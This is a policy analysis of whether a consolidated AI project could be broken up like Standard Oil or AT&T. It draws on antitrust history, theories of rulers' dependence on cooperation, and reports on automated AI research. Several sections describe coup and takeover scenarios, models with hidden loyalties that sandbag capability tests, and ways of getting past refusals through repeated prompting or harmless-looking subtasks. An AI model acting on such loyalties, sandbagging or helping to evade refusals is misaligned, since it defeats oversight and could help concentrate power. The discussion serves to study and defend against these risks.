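Kwoka and Valletti prefer to regulate Facebook's main social network and separate the companies Facebook has bought, because if a court split the network into several copies, they expect users would probably return to one of them. Their recent work is more cautious about undoing completed mergers. In *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (2025), they say that divestitures often seem impractical, and in a January 2026 summary they write that harmful mergers are often discovered only after completion, when the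 harm is hard to fix.

### How much can fourteen cases prove?

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, so fourteen cases can't isolate the effect of each one. Several conditions also tend to occur together. For example, a company with clearly separate parts is easier for outsiders to understand, and its owners can more easily keep shares in each part.

The table also favors famous cases and leaves out monopolies that nobody challenged, so it probably overstates how often outsiders could learn what a monopolist was doing. If a company had hidden its conduct completely, there would have been no case to include.

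The cases aren't independent either. Judges Mehta and Brinkema both followed the appeals court's reasoning in the Microsoft case when they refused to break up Google, so their decisions are stronger evidence of one American precedent's influence than of whether Google could survive a breakup.

Legal action and market change often happened together, so their effects are hard to separate. Standard Oil's share of refining fell by about 2.0 percent a year between 1899 and the 1911 breakup, and by 2.7 percent a year from then until 1920. Crandall sees this as the continuation of an existing trend, though the decline was about a third faster after the breakup. We can't settle the question with these figures, partly because the earlier ones measure refining capacity and the 1920 one measures crude oil used.

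Comparing two attempts to break up the same company removes some of these problems, as with Ohio's failed case against Standard Oil and the later federal case that succeeded. But these two cases differ in more than the power of the court, because the western oil boom and the spread of the car happened between them.

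## How could AI reduce a monopoly's dependence on human cooperation?

The East India Company could not hold India without its Indian soldiers, and it lost the right to govern after many of them revolted. Some political theorists argue that every ruler depends on other people's cooperation. An AI project that could replace most of its staff with AI would depend on them less, and these theories help identify which kinds of dependence would disappear.

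### Why rulers need other people

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, made the broadest version of the argument in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler can't collect the taxes, run the railways and arrest his opponents by himself. His power comes from the people who do these things for him. They obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and if enough of them stop, his orders have no effect. Threats don't free him from this dependence, because the police who carry them out also have to obey.

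Sharp's theory applies, with little change, to a company. The head of an AI developer needs researchers to design the models, engineers to keep the computers running, and lawyers and accountants to deal with people outside the company. Any of these groups could withhold its work, and the hardest to replace could do the most damage.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two co-authors offer a narrower theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate is the people with a say in choosing a leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader with a large coalition has to please it with policies that benefit almost everyone, because he can't afford to bribe so many people. A leader with a small coalition can buy its support with money and jobs.

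The sizes of the coalition and the selectorate also affect loyalty. Suppose a leader needs ten supporters out of a selectorate of a thousand. If the next leader chooses his coalition at random, a supporter who helps overthrow the current leader has about a 1 percent chance of being included, so he has good reason to stay loyal. If a leader needs six hundred supporters, the chance is 60 percent and changing sides is much less risky.

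In a company, the selectorate is roughly the shareholders and directors, and the winning coalition might be a few directors or the holders of most of the voting shares. In a government AI project, the winning coalition might be a few senior officials and the legislators who control the budget. Most employees belong to neither the selectorate nor the winning coalition.

AI could do the work that subjects in Sharp's account threaten to withhold, but it would not by itself take away a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive. However, somebody has to carry out the dismissal by changing the passwords, instructing the bank and, if necessary, escorting him out. If AI systems that obeyed only the chief executive did those jobs, the directors' vote to dismiss him might have no practical effect.

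### Three ways to need fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a few people take power without much human support: AI workers loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. According to the paper, all three ways depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of early 2025. The first two would matter most after governments or armies had started using such systems.

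A "loyal" AI system here is one that developers have trained to put one person's instructions ahead of the law or the organization's rules. A system could become loyal without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but management persuades the company that these would hurt productivity, so the system will help with harmful projects as long as they are legal. In another scenario, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict.

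The report treats this kind of loyalty as unlikely by default, since many people would press for AI systems to follow the law, especially in government. Its greater concern is an emergency in which officials use new systems before anyone has checked them properly.

A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against, because the AI system behaves normally in tests and daily use but serves one person when that person needs it. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do his company's research to build such a loyalty into its next model. That model could build it into its successor, and so on until the government was using a model that secretly worked for him. In 2025 this would have been very difficult, because hiding a loyalty took a lot of technical work by people who might report it, and the deception that researchers could train into models was basic and easy to discover. It therefore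 becomes much easier after a leader has replaced his human researchers with AI.

Exclusive access means a few people can use AI systems much more capable than anyone else's. In 2025 many employees of AI companies could use the newest models, and the public got versions with more safeguards some months later. A company might restrict access as its models became more dangerous but exempt its chief executive. If AI systems took over the research, the company would lose its main reason for letting researchers use the best models. Outsiders might not know how large the gap had become, because a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities.

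Forethought also describes a scenario in which a company automates AI research and then all its other work, replaces its employees, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones and takes over the country.

This illustration requires a great deal to go right for the chief executive, including having a large robot workforce that he can turn to weapons before anyone stops him. A company would need much less to frustrate an ordinary divestiture. Court officers and successor companies have to learn how a business works before they can divide it, and so far they have learned from employees. If AI systems ran the business and gave truthful answers only to the chief executive, a judge could issue the same order that broke up AT&T, but nobody would be able to carry it out.

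Davidson and his co-authors argue that a single AI project would make these risks worse. Nobody outside it would understand hidden loyalties well enough to check its models, and its own checks would depend on AI systems that might have hidden loyalties too. Several projects of similar ability could monitor one another's systems. A single project would also have less reason to share its best models, because it would not be competing for customers. They accept that centralizing AI development could bring the safety and security benefits its supporters expect, but recommend avoiding it unless other dangers make it necessary.

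### How much do refusals matter?

A simple calculation shows why it matters how many people a leader needs. It uses an invented refusal rate, so the results illustrate the reasoning and don't estimate any real risk.

If an order needs *n* people and each independently refuses with probability *p*, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table sets *p* at 1 percent and then changes the other assumptions.

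| Who has to comply | What stops the order | Chance it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people | Any refusal | 0.7% |
| 5 people | Any refusal | 95% |
| 500 people, each with one replacement | Both people refusing for any one job | 95% |
| 500 people | More than ten refusals | 99% |
| 500 people, where each refuser persuades two others | More than ten refusals | 26% |
| 500 copies of one model that all respond alike | The model refusing | 99% |

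A leader who needs 500 people to cooperate will almost certainly meet a refusal, even if each person is 99 percent likely to comply. But if each job has one replacement who is also 99 percent likely to comply, both people will refuse in only one in 10,000 cases. The leader is then as likely to fill every job as if he needed only five people and had no replacements. AI systems could therefore weaken the staff's position before taking over their jobs, if managers could credibly threaten to use AI to replace anyone who refuses.

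Replacement is seldom this easy. A new person needs time to learn the job and may hear why the last one left.

An order can also survive a few refusals. If stopping it takes more than ten, a group of 500 people usually won't stop it, because on average only five will refuse. But if each of those five persuades two colleagues, fifteen people refuse and the order fails. This is why organizing matters so much in Sharp's theory, and why a ruler tries to keep early refusals quiet. An AI workforce could give him more control over whether refusals spread, because he could decide which systems communicate with one another.

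Copies of one model share the same training, so they don't decide independently. If 500 copies all respond alike, the order is as likely to succeed as if it needed only one person. This uniformity can also work against the leader. If developers had trained the model to refuse such an order 90 percent of the time, all 500 copies would usually refuse together, and replacing them with more copies wouldn't help. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends training AI systems to refuse orders that would help someone seize power, and having them alert independent people when anyone gives such an order.

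In practice, copies of a model don't always respond alike, because the wording and context of a request affect the result. A leader could exploit this by asking repeatedly. If a model refused 99 percent of the time and each attempt were independent, it would have a 99.3 percent chance of complying at least once in 500 attempts. The leader could also split the job into pieces that looked harmless. A human employee would probably become suspicious well before the five-hundredth request, whereas a model with no record of earlier attempts would treat each one as new. The report therefore recommends that developers keep logs and review them for patterns across many sessions.

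Shared flaws are another danger. If one project's AI designed most of an army's autonomous weapons, they might all contain the same software weakness. A hacker who found it could take control of many of them at once without persuading any officers.

### Institutions run by AGI

A leader who no longer needs human supporters still grows old and can change his mind. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that it would be technically feasible for an institution run entirely by AGI systems to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. The paper doesn't claim that anyone is likely to do this.

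Governments have fallen in the past because of foreign interference, the aging and death of leaders, new technologies that favored different values, and rebellion. A rebellion can succeed because essential supporters, such as the army, join it or let it happen. If AGI systems with the government's goals did the army's work, a rebellion could no longer succeed this way. A rebellion that all the essential supporters opposed might still succeed, but only if the government was not much stronger than its population.

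An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they did not age. If this is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, and removing a ruler's need for human supporters would matter more than extending the ruler's lifespan.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how such an institution could work. Suppose a dominant government wants its constitution to last forever.

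1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so, for example by designing every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when the text is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them.
4. It regularly restarts the original version to check whether the working copies, which learn as they go, still have the same goals.

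MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Computers can already correct copying errors, so preserving the data is relatively easy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that developers could give an AGI exactly the goals they intended, or keep those goals from shifting as it learned. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate such drift. Their suggestions include frequently resetting AI systems to a tested version and taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences.

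The argument that outsiders couldn't disrupt the institution also assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic power, or that most of the world's powers have agreed to create it. A company that answers to a national government is in a much weaker position, so the claim about millions of years doesn't apply to it, but a more modest form of the argument does. After AT&T's breakup, the managers of the local companies began to oppose their former parent almost at once, because they now worked for someone else. AI systems in those jobs might not change sides. If each successor to an AI project received a copy of a model still loyal to the old leadership, that leadership could keep control even after the breakup divided ownership.

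AGI could also protect a promise to share power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. Whether that is better than an ordinary government depends on who chooses the approved sources and whether the AGI follows that choice.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A monopolist may end up with permanent power even if nobody has the means to secure it at the start, because it can use a short period of secure power to gain a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government can count on about ten years in office. They use that time to make another twenty years very likely, and those twenty to secure a further forty.

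The process doesn't have to be very reliable if each period of power is twice as long as the one before. As an illustration, suppose the first period lasts ten years and each period has a 5 percent chance of failing. A government is then slightly more likely than not to survive thirteen periods, which total about 82,000 years. If every period lasted ten years, the total would be 130. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether a government can really use one period of power to secure a much longer one.

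Older monopolies have mostly failed to do this. Standard Oil's trustees used the years after Ohio's 1892 judgment to move the business to New Jersey, beyond Ohio's reach, but that delayed its breakup by less than twenty years. AT&T used its local monopoly to hold back competitors for decades, but officials changed, technology improved and the company eventually settled.

MacAskill argues that earlier rulers were limited because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and kept encountering unexpected inventions and rivals. He thinks advanced AI could remove or weaken each of these limits. This is plausible for the leaders of a world government with technology far beyond today's, but much less certain for a company or agency that still faces courts, foreign governments and new inventions. MacAskill says he is not confident that events like these will happen, but he considers them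 likely enough to work on now.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made a similar point in 2023. They noted that a gradual approach spreads the cost, allows the technology to improve along the way, and lets a group postpone deciding what it wants to preserve. There might then be no clear moment at which the group's power became permanent. Even the quick antitrust cases took more than three years, so opponents who waited for proof that an AI project was out of control could find that it was too late to break it up.

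### How much AI developers still need their staff

No AI developer is known to run without people. The best public evidence about how far automation has gone comes from Anthropic, which has published more about this than its competitors but has a commercial interest in making its Claude models look capable.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it is based on the number of lines of code, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as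 they would have without AI. The company suspects this estimate is also too high.

Claude can also carry out research that people have defined. Anthropic gave AI agents the open safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

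In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above the "collaborates" level, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

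A person still supervises every task in the 26 percent group, so the figure does not mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers. The index measures how the company does its work, not how long it could continue if the supervisors left. Claude also did the rating. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how each kind was done, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels.

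The people who still do part of the work can slow down the whole job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of code as the new constraint at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. Under that law, if people do a tenth of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, the whole job can go at most ten times faster.

A later report on Anthropic's workforce gives a similar picture. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But the agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Some of that waiting may only be from people leaving sessions open while they do something else. Still, if the staff stopped working, many of the agents would soon have no instructions.

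Anthropic has not shrunk either. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports that it tripled in size within a year, while the share of junior people among its technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. Managers now want people with judgment who can work independently. These may be the employees whose refusal to cooperate would hurt the company most, because they are hard to replace. But if hiring eventually stopped growing, a company that had recruited few juniors would have a smaller group to keep satisfied.

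An outside study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work but not yet replacing its researchers. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR had access to the company's data and staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A separate calculation from the company's benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential material from the published report, and it cut most of the evidence that METR thought best supported the report's conclusions.

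Other evidence is weaker than it appears. In February, Anthropic argued that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this judgment relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the tests that might have settled the question. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* notes that Anthropic's June report doesn't separate the gains from AI-assisted research from those due to more computing power, more data and human ideas. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warned that the public knows almost nothing about automated AI research except what companies choose to release.

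People are also losing their view of the work faster than they are losing their jobs. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an automatic monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human. This may be the only practical way to supervise so many agents. But employees can't object to work that nobody has seen, and whoever controls the monitors decides which transcripts people see.

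The number of people a monopoly needs could become dangerously small even without full automation. Anthropic considers a future in which people still set the direction and judge the results, but a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. With the 1 percent refusal rate used earlier, an order that needed all 10,000 people would have practically no chance of going ahead without a refusal, compared with a 37 percent chance for one that needed 100. For 100 people to do that much work, the company would need much better AI than it had in 2026, though the AI wouldn't have to replace all human staff, as the coup scenarios assume it does.

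### When staff and soldiers refused

OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much power the staff of an AI developer could have. On November 17, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Altman returned that week, and most of the directors left.

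In the terms of *The Logic of Political Survival*, the chief executive legally needed the support of only a few directors. The employees had no vote, but they could quit and leave the board in charge of an almost empty company. Their threat to quit was unusually credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also had a financial interest in the company's survival, so they were not necessarily defending a principle.

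The episode is strong evidence that OpenAI depended on its staff, but the staff used that power to restore a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove. Employees can protect a leader from a legal check as well as check him themselves. If AI systems had been able to do the research in 2023, the board might have ignored the letter, or a chief executive who controlled those systems might have ignored the board.

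In 2026, employees of AI companies supported a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories warned that AI might advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked for the means to pace the whole industry's progress. Because they made a request, whereas OpenAI's staff had threatened to stop working, the statement is better evidence of what employees feared than of what they could force a company to do.

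A single employee's departure can also have an effect without disrupting the work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure added to public alarm in the days before several industry leaders called for slower progress. His resignation alone can't explain those calls, because OpenAI's models had recently hacked another company. But it shows that an employer can do without someone's labor and still have reason to worry about what that person tells the public. An AI workforce could also remove this source of information, unless developers trained the systems to report wrongdoing and gave them an independent party to report to.

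In a recent example involving armed force, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command later testified that he was ordered to have lawmakers dragged out of the building, and that he told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge over the Han River. Other soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force against the crowd. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 lawmakers who had got into the chamber voted to end martial law.

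The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It attributed the lawmakers' quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Few of the soldiers and police needed to refuse openly, because the vote could go ahead if enough of them were slow. They could also see the crowd and one another, so the simple calculation's assumption that they acted independently does not hold.

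No army has yet been able to replace soldiers like these entirely with machines. If Yoon had commanded autonomous troops, the result would have depended on how their developers had trained them to respond to an order to remove elected lawmakers. The developers would have had to choose that response before deployment, whereas human soldiers could decide at the gates whether to obey.

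## Would a consolidated AI project be harder to undo?

AI developers still depended on their staff in 2026, so for now the difficulty of undoing a project depends mostly on other things, such as whether the government that would have to act against the project also owns it. The older cases suggested seven conditions that help to undo a monopoly. The table gives a rough judgment of each for a single private company, a US government project and a project run by a coalition of governments, assuming AI somewhat better than the systems of 2026.

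| Condition | Private company | US government | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority able to compel | Yes, if the government is willing | Congress, with difficulty | None above the members |
| Rivals or customers want entry | Customers, and foreign rivals | Customers, and foreign rivals | Customers, and any rival outside the coalition |
| Separable parts | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly, and already in several countries |
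| Owners keep most wealth | Possible | Doesn't apply | Possible |
| Outsiders can learn what it does | Partly | Little, if it is secret | Members can, others hardly |
| Managers and staff carry it out | Yes, while it needs them | Yes, while it needs them | Yes, while it needs them |
| Field already changing | Yes, if others may train models | Yes, mainly abroad | Only outside the coalition |

Few of the differences between the columns are due to AI. The government project would be hard to undo mainly because it belongs to the state and can keep secrets. A state telephone company with a classified network would have been hard to undo for the same reasons.

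### Who could order a breakup?

A private company would be the easiest of the three to overrule. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that the company's home government starts with far more armed force than the company, can monitor it, and can seize it or threaten to once the company looks too powerful.

But a seizure would only give the same power to a new owner, as when Parliament took India from the East India Company. Forethought expects that a government would probably step in if a private company were about to build AGI, and that the result would be a hastily set up national project.

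Automation might make a project's power easier to transfer through a seizure but harder to disperse through a breakup. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a forum post, argues that taking over a company is harder when its employees are critical to production. If automation replaced those employees, a seizure may need little more than control of the computers and passwords, but a breakup would still need people who know how to divide the business.

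Congress could end a national project by statute, as it ended the AEC's monopoly on civilian reactors. It would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and the president might gain the most from the project. Congress never gave up the government's control of atomic weapons, which are the closer comparison if the AI has military uses.

Only a coalition's members would have legal authority over it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and major decisions, including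 changes to the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other members could have at most 48 percent, so they could not change or dissolve the project without American consent. COMSAT had a similar hold over Intelsat's interim agreement.

### How independent is the American government?

A private project would be easier to undo only if the government were willing to act against it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

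By December the federal government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Its stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel had been worth as much as $61 billion but had fallen to roughly $41 billion, Mint reported in October in *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. President Trump had also considered a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a newspaper report that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds.

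Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, government contracts and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure, and so has already begun. He thinks small, passive stakes could help give the public a share of the profits, but he warns against a government being an AI company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once.

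Of these roles, being a shareholder may matter least in a breakup. Standard Oil's shareholders got a proportional share of every successor, and a government shareholder could too. It would lose more from a remedy that let in competitors and reduced profits. Being a customer is probably a bigger problem. The Defense Department owned no part of AT&T in the 1950s, but it protected the company because it relied on Bell Labs.

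The government has also left much of the supervision of AI to the companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called this "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to work out the standards themselves.

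Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead has a reason to protect its strongest developer.

Other officials have been more willing to confront the companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about security incidents and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, and that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force.

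The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI shows that a federal agency can still demand records from the leading AI companies. But the investigation concerns risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), so it is weak evidence that anyone would try to break up one of these companies. An earlier FTC inquiry, in 2024, looked at competition, particularly partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

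The state attorneys general don't work for the president, and Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. The attorneys general and Congress could both pressure a private project that the White House wanted to protect. State consumer law probably wouldn't apply to a federal project, which would leave Congress as the main check.

### Rivals and people who understand the technology

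MCI and PanAmSat were ready to compete before the government fully opened their markets. The companies best placed to compete with a consolidated AI project would already have merged into it, or the government would have shut them down. Hadshar and Davidson add that competing developers have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. Without those developers, a judge would have fewer independent experts to call as witnesses, and those experts would have less recent experience.

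This condition is easy to meet in 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the strongest model at some point in recent years, so a company that falls behind can evidently catch up. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of models that trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them, and anyone with enough computers can run the model.

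Consolidation would remove the first of these checks within the United States, because no other American developer would be left to take the lead. Models already published would remain available but become outdated. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, a model published a year before the ban on outside training would already be limited to tasks an eighth as long as the newest models could handle. Developers in China could keep publishing newer models unless their government stopped them.

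A coalition could shut out more competitors. MacAskill's draft treaty would require members to get permission before training any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Non-members who trained such models without permission would lose all AI-related trade with the coalition. Intelsat's members also agreed at first not to allow separate satellite systems, and competitors had to wait about twenty years for full access. But Intelsat's potential competitors could learn how satellites worked from published research, whereas a single AI project might keep its best methods secret.

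### Chips, machines and electricity

The supply chain is the best reason to doubt that an AI project could soon escape outside control. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Forethought's Intelsat report concludes that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites.

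MacAskill lists threats that allied governments could make if the United States pursued AGI alone. They could threaten to withhold chips or machines, supply China instead, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. He concedes that many of these threats seem far-fetched today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all influence over it.

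An embargo would work slowly. Chips already in a data center keep running, so the project would lose its ability to grow but keep the models and computers it had. It could also stockpile chips in advance. If its AI was already good enough to design and run chip factories, the embargo might come too late.

Washington is also trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. Mint counts 14 federal equity deals in semiconductors, including $150 million for xLight, which makes lasers for chip production. The Defense Department and private investors also put $2.15 billion into Korea Zinc for fear that China could cut off important materials.

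A government could act faster against a private company by cutting the power to its data center, which it could do within a day. This works less well when the government owns the data center.

A consolidated project could also depend on outsiders for money. MacAskill estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Unless it could earn that much itself, a project would have to keep going back to investors or legislators, as the East India Company had to keep going back to Parliament.

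A coalition of the kind MacAskill proposes would weaken the supply-chain check on the project as a whole, because most of the countries that could withhold chips or the machines to make them would be members. Members could still withhold supplies from one another. The Netherlands, for example, could stop ASML from supplying American sites. This would give smaller members some protection against the United States, but it would not protect countries outside the coalition if the members agreed among themselves.

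### Copying the weights

An AI project would be easier to divide than most older monopolies in one respect, because every successor company could have a complete copy of the model, whereas only one can own a given pipeline. AT&T's planners spent months deciding who would own switching centers that handled both local and long-distance calls. A court dividing an AI project would not have to choose which company got the model, though it would have to make sure each also got the code and know-how to improve it. In United Shoe's breakup, buyers were likewise offered designs and training without the factory.

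Computing power can't be copied. Each successor company would need enough chips to serve customers and train its next model, and if the original project kept nearly all of them, the other companies could barely use the model they received. An effective breakup would therefore also have to divide the data centers. Because these are separate buildings, often in different states, dividing them seems more like dividing Standard Oil's refineries than separating Windows from Office.

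A government could also make the leading developer share its weights without breaking it up. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the developer to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold each year, competitors could buy a model about a year behind the best. The rule depends on having competitors who can use the weights, so it would do little good after consolidation unless the government first helped new ones start, as it did in aluminum.

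Copying gives thieves more targets, which defeats one of the main purposes of having a single project. Copying is also very hard to reverse, because a successor that misused its copy could make more of them before anyone took it away.

If the project belonged to a private company, its shareholders could easily be compensated with shares in each successor. Rockefeller's fortune tripled after Standard Oil was broken up. But it might be impossible to compensate the people in charge of an AI project. *AI centralization and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) observes that whoever controls such a project keeps more options open by holding on to it than by sharing power. A chief executive or president who expected the project to decide the global balance of power would be giving up something that shares can't replace. The US government sold its uranium enrichment business partly because it was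 expensive, but it wouldn't have that reason to sell a profitable AI project.

### How fast would a court have to be?

The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, and its local telephone companies became independent about nine years later, in January 1984. If the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubled every four months, it would double 27 times in that time. The table also shows a slower rate, with the results rounded.

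| Episode | Time taken | Doublings, one every four months | Doublings, one every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, from suit to separation | 9 years | 27 | 15 |
| Standard Oil, from suit to Supreme Court ruling | 4½ years | 13½ | 8 |
| AT&T, from settlement to separation | 2 years | 6 | 3 |
| American Tobacco, carrying out the breakup | 8 months | 2 | 1 |

This comparison of speeds is not a forecast. Twenty-seven doublings would turn a one-hour task into a task of 134 million hours, or about 67,000 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend could last that long, or what such a number would mean if it did.

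The two years between AT&T's settlement and its separation may be the more worrying figure, because the company had already agreed to the breakup and its managers were working hard to finish it. At the faster rate, AI would go through six doublings in two years, so a plan based on the project's models at the time of the settlement would be badly out of date by the separation.

A court could partly avoid this problem by dividing assets that stay important for a long time, as Bell's local lines did. The nearest equivalent in AI may be data centers and contracts for future chips, since a developer needs them whichever model it is training.

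Enforcers can also use AI. The examiner in the Standard Oil case took most of two years to assemble a record of about 12,000 pages, and an AI system could search that much text very quickly. It could also help a monitor read a defendant's source code. But it would do less to speed up hearings and appeals. The appeals court in Washington will hear the Google search case in January 2027, sixteen months after Judge Mehta chose the remedy, and that delay alone is long enough for four doublings. And after consolidation, the best AI available to the Justice Department might come from the defendant.

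Presidents and legislatures can act much faster than courts. A president could stop a private project's data centers from training new models long before a judge ruled. Slow courts are therefore a reason to rely on other parts of the government to undo a private project. Court delays matter less for a national project, because its opponents would mostly be waiting for an election or a vote in Congress.

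### For and against a single project

Hadshar and Davidson, who lean against centralizing because it would concentrate power, accept that a single project could license its models to other companies and submit to checks and balances, but they consider these weaker than competition. A developer with rivals has to sell good products to survive, while a single project would share access only as long as its own policy required it. People outside the project would also have less capable AI of their own, making it harder for them to resist.

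They are much more confident that the question is uncertain than that their answer is right. A single project might be the only way to keep the weights secure, or regulation might fail to restrain competing companies. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 percent. Someone who thought the chance was much higher could accept their other arguments and still prefer a single project, if it made AI safer.

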